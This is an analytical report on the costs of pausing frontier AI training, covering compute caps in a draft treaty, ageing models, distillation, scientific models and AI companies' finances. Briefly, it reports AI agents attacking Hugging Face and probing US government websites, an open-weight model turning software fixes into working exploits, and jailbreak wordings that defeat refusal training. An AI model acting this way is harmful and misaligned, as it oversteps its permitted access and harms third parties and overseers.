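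Light post-training is better at changing a model's habits. Developers could train a model to search whenever an answer may have changed, and to admit ignorance instead of declaring a new paper fake. *HALLMARK* suggests this kind of training explains more of the difference between models than how recent their cutoffs are. Developers could do much of this training before a pause began, so models could keep its benefits even if the pause allowed only inference.

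Developers can give a model broad new knowledge by continuing its original training on newer text. Li and colleagues updated a model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) every month and compared it with models retrained from scratch about every two years. The updated model did about as well on general web text and used 2.6 times less computing in total. Half of the text in each update had to be old, because otherwise the model gradually got worse on text from the earlier web. But the old text made results worse on fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch, and the retrained models still did better on some tests.

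Today's best models are far larger than the ones Li and colleagues tested, and developers also put them through a lot of post-training. Developers would probably have to repeat some of that post-training after each update, a step Li and colleagues did not test.

### What an update would cost

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the sum should count only those active ones. A model with 200 billion active parameters that trains on 100 billion new tokens needs

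6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^11) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A thousand H100 chips could do this in under three days. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost somewhat over $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI company. But 100 billion tokens is not much text. Each monthly web snapshot that Li and colleagues used contained 100 to 500 billion tokens after basic filtering, so an annual update of this size would require careful selection of text. Adding an equal amount of old text to prevent forgetting would double the computing.

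The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit for such updates. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training and limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP. The table applies the treaty's limits to several updates.

| Training | FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion active parameters, 8 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |
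| 20 billion active parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| 200 billion active parameters, 80 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| 200 billion active parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| The same, with as much old text again | 2.4 × 10^23 | Banned |

The draft treaty would ban the example update, which is slightly over the limit. A developer could get under the limit by using 80 billion tokens or by updating a smaller model.

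The result would change if the original training counted towards the total. Suppose the large model first trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 24 times the treaty's general limit of 10^24 FLOP, so training it on even one more sentence would be illegal. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting only the new run. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people disagree about whether a threshold should cover the original training alone or later training as well.

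Whether the original run counts toward the cap matters less when the cap is higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three other proposals with strict limits, one at 10^25 FLOP and two, including Aguirre's, at 10^27. Counting the original run would still block any update of the example model under the 10^25 limit, but would make no practical difference under the 10^27 limits.

The draft treaty's articles on definitions and training limit each run but give no rule for adding successive runs together. Twelve monthly updates of 80 billion tokens each would all stay below the limit but total more than 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve every update and might well refuse, because a series of updates could make the model more capable as well as more current. The treaty's exemptions can cover medical technology, so a medical model might get larger updates than a general one.

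### Attackers who keep learning

A frozen model would keep recommending the library versions it learned about, including any since found to have security flaws. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites research in which models suggested outdated functions even when safer ones existed, mainly because their training data was old. Ordinary software can prevent many of these mistakes by checking each library against a current list of known flaws.

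Safeguards are harder to maintain when a model is frozen. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and people keep finding wordings that get round the training. Developers can normally respond by training the model further. If the weights can't change, a wording that works today will still work next year, and attackers can share it and build on it.

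A company could still add a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Training one usually takes little computing power, so the draft treaty would probably allow it. Under an inference-only pause, the company would have only old filters, hand-written rules and human monitoring. A bank would likewise be unable to retrain its fraud detector as fraudsters learned which payments it missed.

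Defenders would have some advantages, because attackers' models would also be frozen and defenders could use their own models to find and repair flaws in old software. None of the studies above followed a frozen model's safeguards for several years, so they don't show how the balance between attackers and defenders would shift. Safeguards would still probably go out of date faster than anything else in a frozen model, because people are actively trying to defeat them.

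### One, three and five years

The table gives rough estimates for models that get no further training. It assumes no retrieval except where it says otherwise.

| Use | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, school subjects and editing | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | Small loss as syllabuses and usage change |
| Current affairs | Useless without retrieval | Good with retrieval | Usable with retrieval, but with more outdated background |
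| Programming | Small loss | Noticeable loss with new libraries | Large loss with new tools, small loss with old code |
| Basic medical advice | Small loss | Needs current guidelines | Needs current guidelines and careful checking |
| Law and tax | Wrong wherever the rules have changed | Unreliable without current texts | Unreliable without current texts and expert review |
| Hospital risk scores | Percentages may be wrong | Percentages often wrong | Ranking may also suffer |
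| Safeguards and fraud detection | Probably weaker | Probably poor | Unknown |

The one-year estimates have reasonable support, except those for law and safeguards. The main evidence for the three-year estimates for language models is GPT-3.5's record on news questions. The five-year estimates are mostly extrapolation, except those for hospital models, which researchers have followed for a decade.

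Ageing would also lower the share of AI's benefit that a pause preserves. If existing models in the worked example lost five percentage points of their original potential each year after the first, they would yield 162 units over five years instead of 185, and the pause would preserve 57 per cent of the benefit rather than 65. If retrieval and small updates recovered half of that loss, the pause would preserve 61 per cent. Even without those remedies, ageing would remove only 23 units, compared with the 100 lost by not having new models.

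## How much would training below a compute cap still add?

Under a compute cap, developers could still train new models, as long as no single run exceeded the limit. Training methods keep improving, so a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2029 should produce a better general model than a run of the same size today. Specialised models might improve even faster. Both gains would add to the benefits of existing models and of updates to them.

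### How the same computing comes to buy more

Developers can get more out of a fixed amount of computing by finding better algorithms, such as a network design that learns faster from the same text, or by choosing better data. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or train a model for one field instead of many.

Better data seems to account for more of what is usually called algorithmic progress than the name suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections published between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP for each. The 2025 data gave the same results as the 2019 data with a twelfth of the compute. The 2025 design needed slightly more than a quarter of the compute that the 2019 design did. Together, the newer data and design reduced the compute needed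 about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Most other estimates are higher, and come from comparing how much compute successive published models needed to reach the same test scores. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts the yearly saving at about 3.5-fold, close to the threefold figure that the draft treaty relies on. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold by tracking the least compute any model needed to reach each level, including levels that earlier models had already reached. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold once post-training is included, but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50. All of these estimates rest on little data, because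 companies seldom publish how much compute they used.

The table applies some of these rates to a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, assuming that nobody restricts the research. It compares that run with a 10^26 FLOP run using 2026 methods. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Yearly saving | Source | What a 10^24 run is worth after three years | Time until it matches a 10^26 run |
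|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models only | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | The draft treaty's figure | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 2 years |

The last column matters because people would still have the existing models during the pause. A new general model that hadn't caught up with them would mostly just be cheaper. That would help with the many tasks for which the best models cost too much, but it wouldn't provide the abilities that opponents of a pause say people would be waiting for.

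Ho and colleagues also place models on a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year at constant compute. But a model with a hundredth of the compute scores about 0.77 points lower, so capped models would need most of three years to catch up with today's best. After three years, they would be about 0.1 points ahead of today's best, while uncapped models would be 1.65 points ahead. These figures are only a rough guide, because better methods could add anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

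### Did past progress depend on scale?

Every row of the table except the first may be too optimistic. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind that gain. They removed inventions from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that the ones they could not test reduced it by less than another factor of ten. In small models, that leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

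Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the biggest inventions save more compute as models grow. Transformers, which language models now use, needed about an eighth of the compute of their predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and about a 29th to reach a harder one. If that trend is extended to the scale of 2023 models, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads cuts it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that the researchers can reconstruct.

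The historical rate of efficiency gains may not continue under a compute cap. Measured against an LSTM, a certain kind of modern transformer appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year, but only because developers keep making it bigger. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. If developers stopped making it bigger, the yearly gain over the LSTM would disappear.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone trains a larger model. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because those were what they were looking for. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work well at 10^24 FLOP.

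The evidence for dependence on scale is also weaker than the 88 per cent figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. They covered inventions only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI researchers think that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests.

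A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also permit experiments that are large by historical standards. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer reports a training compute of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for its largest model, and the cap would allow a run over 40,000 times that size. AI companies already spend most of their compute on experiments, and a limit on each run would still let them do hundreds of runs just below it. But some ideas may need larger runs than the cap allows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and check. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, because the model was too weak to benefit.

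So under a long-standing cap, it seems safer to assume a yearly compute saving of two- or threefold than tenfold, and the saving would be smaller if the treaty's restrictions on research worked. With a twofold saving each year, capped models would need more than six years to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

### Following a frontier that has stopped

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are often cited as proof that developers can do nearly as well with much less compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in early 2026. The gap is wider for some skills. It is six to seven months for hacking (Barry,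 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and about seven months for working out from photographs how furniture fits together (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

These lags are weak evidence about a cap at 10^24 FLOP, because the leading open-weight models take more compute than that to train. DeepSeek-R1, which trailed the frontier by 130 days at its release in early 2025, took four times as much. A better example is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It took about as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly a third of the cap, and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that the compute needed for the same performance falls two- to fivefold each year.

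The followers also had leaders to learn from. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the answers of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Ho doubts that followers invent faster than leaders, and points out that leaders can copy followers too. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, and Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks the tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several. The followers' own ideas would then have to make up for a gap of perhaps two- or threefold.

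Distillation can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. About four billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough to pass much of its reasoning skill to another model. But the student has to be large enough. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Students also tend to do worse at recalling facts and at tasks the teacher's answers didn't cover.

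During a pause, developers could use existing frontier models to train capped ones, which might come close to matching them within a year or two. That would make the early years better than the table suggests, but not the later ones. Epoch AI notes that this kind of training, called distillation, doesn't raise the highest level of capability anyone can reach. Once capped models had caught up, any further progress would have to come from new methods and data, so MIRI's 60-fold rate is a poor guide to that later period.

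A cap would also need a rule for the compute that the teacher uses to produce tokens. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Four billion tokens from R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, took only 3 × 10^20 FLOP. But a trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion active parameters would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the limit.

### Would small models catch up anyway?

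In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that developers with small budgets will eventually do almost as well as those with huge ones. They rely on a well-known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, cannot fall below 1.7 because some of what people write is unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in training compute, adjusted for better methods, removes 30 per cent of the loss above that floor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the paper's main example, one developer always spends $1,000 and another increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. The second developer's advantage grows at first, peaks after three or four years and then shrinks.

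The paper's small developer has a fixed budget in dollars, so it benefits as chips get cheaper. A cap in FLOP would take that benefit away. Suppose a capped developer starts at 10^24 FLOP, and without a pause the leader would have started at 10^26 and increased its compute fivefold a year. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year for both, as the paper assumes, the formula gives a gap in loss of 0.10 at the start. The gap would peak at about 0.11 after a year, then fall to 0.08 after five years and 0.04 after ten. By this measure, a cap would reduce performance less over time, but the convergence would take a decade or more.

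The gap in predicting text is probably not the one that matters. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, as most real work does. They are also unsure whether their result applies to models that learn from their own attempts, as recent models do when they practise mathematics. Such models aren't limited to imitating human text. The paper's data on small models were inconclusive, with the gap on one test either constant or growing. Gundlach's later work on scale also undermines the assumption that methods improve equally fast for small and large models.

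### A whole budget for biology

Some advocates of a targeted pause expect much more from specialisation. They estimate that putting all of a frontier model's compute and data budget into biology would improve its abilities there by a factor of 10 to 100. They don't define the factor, but it plausibly refers to compute. If biology receives between 1 and 10 per cent of a general model's training, giving it all of the training would multiply its share by 10 to 100. The gain would be that large only if the rest of the general model's training had contributed nothing to its abilities in biology, and if there were enough biological data to use the extra compute.

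Finance offers a rough test of the first condition. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on data that was about half financial text, using roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Xianzhi Li and colleagues then compared it with GPT-4, which took about a hundred times as much compute and was not specialised in finance. On linked series of questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. GPT-4 was also better at judging the tone of financial news, though not at picking out the names of people and companies. So in most of these tasks, specialisation helped less than a hundredfold increase in compute, though it could still have helped as much as a tenfold increase.

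In medicine the gains look smaller. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with extra medical training, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 with better prompts and no extra training. Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made a fairer comparison by testing medical models against the general models they were built from. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was clearly better in 12 per cent of cases and clearly worse in 38 per cent. These were mostly small models with modest amounts of extra training, so medical training at frontier scale might do better.

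Specialisation has helped far more where the data aren't language. No amount of text about proteins would have taught a chatbot to predict their shapes as AlphaFold does, and training AlphaFold took less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier model's compute. For problems like this, even a factor of 100 understates the gain. But that gain came from using the right data and design, and much more compute might add little. On ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, the 15-billion-parameter version of the protein model ESM-2 predicts no better than the 650-million-parameter version.

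Data may run short too. ESM3, the successor to ESM-2, was trained on 771 billion distinct tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP on a model of its size would have to go through them about 220 times, and one on a model ten times larger about 22 times. Patel and Han note that training on the same text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower-quality text. Biologists could collect more sequences, but the extra compute alone wouldn't yield a hundredfold gain.

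The estimate therefore seems plausible for some work with sequences and measurements, but much too high for most work that involves reading, reasoning and planning experiments, which is much of what a virtual biologist would have to do.

### Which scientific models would fit?

A frontier-sized biology run would use a hundred times the compute the draft treaty allows, so it would need an exemption from officials. The table compares some existing scientific models with the limit. The figures for AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, are estimates based on the chips and training time their developers reported. The other figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

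| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty, without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | About 3 × 10^21 | Free to train |
| GraphCast | Weather | About 10^22 | Close to needing approval |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned by a narrow margin |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned |

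Training AlphaFold 2 used about 0.3 per cent of the compute allowed under the cap. ESM3 would fit under the cap if its developers cut its training data by 7 per cent, which would hardly affect the model. The Arc Institute would have to cut Evo 2's training compute by more than half.

A cap at this level would therefore have prevented few of narrow AI's achievements so far. It would matter more for the next generation of biology models, if larger ones turn out to be better. The treaty's exemption for safe, specialised AI could allow them, but officials would have to decide whether a model that designs working viral genomes is safe, and they could not judge that from the compute used to train it.

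### When the cap stops working

Training general models below the cap starts to give people new abilities when it produces a model more capable than any that exist, which is what the pause was meant to prevent. So the last column of the first table shows both how long people would wait for those abilities and how long the cap alone would prevent such a model.

Raising the cap shortens both times. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would let capped models match a 10^26 run in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If progress at fixed compute is slow, the original cap would last a decade, and general training under it would add little besides cheaper models. If progress is fast, the cap would fail within a few years. Capped models could also become dangerous before they matched the best existing ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight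 model about half a year behind the frontier in hacking, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, or restrict the research that improves them. A falling threshold would start to cover scientific models. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the limit would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, which is less than the smaller version of Evo 2 used. If they cut it sixfold each year, the limit would have to drop to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and GraphCast would exceed it too. Each of these models would need an exemption, although none had become more dangerous.

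Restrictions on research would spare narrow models if inspectors could tell work on better weather forecasts from work on better general training. They often couldn't tell from the method alone, because a better way to train transformers may improve both protein models and chatbots. Barnett expects any pause longer than a few months to need some research restrictions. These would hold back cheaper general models as well as more capable ones, so people would lose some of the savings that make existing abilities affordable.

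## Would companies keep running existing models, and could progress restart?

The five-year worked example assumed that existing models would stay on sale throughout a pause and that progress would resume afterward. But companies will keep running their models only while it is profitable, or while investors cover the losses. A pause would leave them with spare chips and staff, which should help their customers. It would also disappoint investors, who paid for many of those chips because they expected much better models.

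### What a pause would free for customers

Companies can use most AI chips either to train models or to run them (inference). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training, whereas R&D had taken the larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates 2025 spending of $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

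A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would free much less computing than a pause on all R&D. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers use most of their R&D computing for other work, such as experiments. The table uses the 2025 shares to show how much more computing customers would get under three rules. The first row assumes that final training runs take a quarter of R&D computing.

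| Rule | OpenAI's customers | Anthropic's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs stop, experiments continue | 25% more | 38% more |
| Customers get at least 70% of computing | 40% more | 75% more |
| Customers get all of it | 100% more | 150% more |

Even doubling customers' computing power would put them only about six months ahead. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate its customers would have twice as much in six months even if the share spent on R&D stayed the same. A pause would therefore keep customers ahead only if companies kept buying chips. The leading developers also use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If they all divided it as OpenAI does, stopping their R&D entirely would free less than a quarter of the world's total.

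People would probably use the extra computing, at least at first. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Some of that growth in demand presumably came from better models, so demand might level off if the models stopped improving.

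Engineers would also keep finding ways to serve more people with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may explain part of the difference, but better software would keep reducing costs during a pause.

Staff could also move to working on customers' problems. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a company pausing alone should move its researchers to alignment and product work rather than fire them. A company that pauses voluntarily can also define the pause around its existing teams, which would disrupt its other work less than an industry-wide rule would.

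The researcher Beren Millidge fears that without a pause, companies racing towards recursive self-improvement might outbid everyone else for computing power, so customers would have to compete harder for it. There is some sign of this. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, which has its own AI division. Millidge's forecast is plausible, but it doesn't yet describe how the companies behave. OpenAI gave its users a larger share of its computing power in 2025 than in 2024, which is the opposite of what he predicted.

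### Reserving a share for customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that the United States could slow AI development by legally requiring AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 70 per cent, to run models for outside customers. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research, with the results and most of the code published so that companies would gain little by using this share to make models more capable. The remaining 5 per cent would go to other research and training.

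A minimum of 100 per cent would amount to a pause, because companies would have to leave idle any computing power they couldn't sell. They would then have a strong reason to cut prices until they found enough users, and less reason to buy more chips.

The scheme needs several more rules to work, because otherwise a company could let an outside firm use its model to produce training data, count that as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data, and auditors with the same access as employees would check that they comply. The ban on training on customers' data would hurt users, since companies could no longer learn from the mistakes found in customers' records.

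An international pause could disrupt existing services much more. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed to one without preparing, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips, because other countries could not otherwise be sure it wasn't training models. With enough preparation, engineers could modify the chips' surroundings so that the chips could run models but not train them. Whether existing models would carry on as before therefore depends partly on technical work that governments would have to do before the pause.

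### Would existing models pay for themselves?

If a pause had begun in 2025, companies probably would not have kept running their existing models. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, based on projections from late that year, show revenue of $4.5 billion and total costs of $9.7 billion. Even if it had spent nothing on R&D computing, the company would have lost about $1.1 billion unless it had also cut staff or other costs.

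The financial picture was much better by late 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion, a margin of 11 per cent. Adjusted margins leave out some costs, but this one still suggests that customers' payments now cover most of the company's spending, including on research.

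Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the same quarter. If R&D still took 60 per cent of that, as in 2025, serving customers cost about $4 billion, less than a quarter of revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives an even higher margin, 85 per cent, which must leave out most of the company's costs and probably counts only the cost of serving customers. So selling access to existing models looks profitable for Anthropic, at least at current prices. These figures don't show whether OpenAI makes money on its much larger number of users, many of whom pay nothing.

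During a pause, Anthropic could not simply stop paying for computing it no longer needed. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, roughly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like. If a pause stopped revenue from growing, the computing commitments could become a serious problem. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough for more than three years of computing at its recent rate of spending, so a short pause would be unlikely to ruin it.

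How many customers a company lost during a pause would depend on who else had paused. If only American companies paused, the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would catch up in about a year, and they could then offer better models. In a worldwide pause, customers would have no better model to switch to. But rivals might still match the best existing models, if the rules allowed it, and push prices down. Lower prices would help users but make it harder for the companies to meet their commitments.

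Investors are also paying for the prospect of better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's document as saying that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan to build infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. Investors probably would not pay for all of it if they could not expect better models for ten years. Commitments of $800 billion would make little sense for a business that sold the same models every year, although Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race for the most capable models may not be the companies' best sales pitch.

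Even so, a company can fail without its models disappearing. Its data centres and weights would still be worth something to a buyer, who wouldn't have to repay what they cost to create. Many telephone companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, but their fibre-optic cables kept carrying traffic under new owners. Paid services that cover their running costs would probably survive in the same way. Free ones look more vulnerable, since companies offer them partly to win customers for later products.

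A collapse in AI investment would also hurt people who never use AI. Data centre builders and their suppliers would lose work, though much of it would have ended anyway once construction finished. The harm would spread further if the collapse caused banks or other lenders to fail.

### The delays of 2026

Two leading companies have already delayed some of their training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company also halted, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, models learn from the results of their own attempts. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning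 run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting for better security.

Customers seem to have noticed very little when OpenAI halted training. According to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still ship soon and that the halt affected only later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. By November, its customers had GPT-6.2 Astra.

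Anthropic's delay was different because the company says no incident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Its existing models stayed on sale, and its other research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If useful capabilities depend on the same research, they will presumably also arrive only a few days late.

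These cases show that a company can stop a training run without switching off its products. They are poor evidence about a pause of several years, because both companies had newer models almost ready, kept doing research, and could resume whenever they chose. Investors therefore had no reason to think better models had stopped coming. Nobody has yet seen how customers or lenders behave when an AI company has nothing new to offer for three years.

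OpenAI's halt showed one way a pause might increase the computing that existing services need. The company now monitors its most capable models more closely during research, and this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running the models. If governments required the same monitoring when customers use the models, it would take up about a sixth of the total, leaving customers less of the computing that a pause had freed.

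### Could progress restart?

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period in which funding and interest collapse. In wolajacy's view, AI progress is driven only by Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and by rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets. Wolajacy considers investors easily frightened, citing their reaction to a recent crisis around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Wolajacy expects that they would be hard to win back once they left, and that only Moore's law would then drive progress.

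This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not to rule one out. If chips doubled in power for the same money every two years and spending stayed flat, developers would need about 13 years to get a hundred times as much computing. At the rate OpenAI has been growing, it takes a little over three. That would be a severe slowdown, but the argument leaves out better training methods, which would make each chip more useful. Funding also recovered after the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s, when AI had far fewer paying customers.

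A few weeks before wolajacy's post, Katja Grace wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that she sees little risk of people stopping AI development and then failing to resume it for an extremely long time. She argues that people will not forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to someone who is on fire refusing to let anyone put it out in case they can never get warm again. She also doubts that people today are so much more capable of acting than their successors that they must do everything now.

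Grace is probably right that AI would not be abandoned permanently only because investors lost confidence. But some technologies stay abandoned for decades even when everyone remembers them. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003 and haven't started again, largely because too few people would pay what it cost. AI already has customers who pay tens of billions of dollars a year, so politics seems more likely than a lack of money to prevent a restart. A government that had banned frontier training might keep the ban long after the danger had passed, and Grace's argument is less reassuring about that.

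Few of the best-known campaigners want AI to stop forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he and his co-author, Nate Soares, would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They want people to take the time to do it safely. But they set no date, and the treaty drafted at their institute might last for decades, long enough for today's researchers to retire and many of today's companies to disappear.

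The AI Futures Project worries about the opposite problem, that AI might advance extremely fast after an international pause if companies had kept buying chips and a huge stock of computing became available for training. To discourage countries from breaking a pause agreement, the forecasters have proposed a system in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips. A fast restart would let people recover delayed benefits much sooner than in the worked example, where developers never caught up, but it would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes in each new model.
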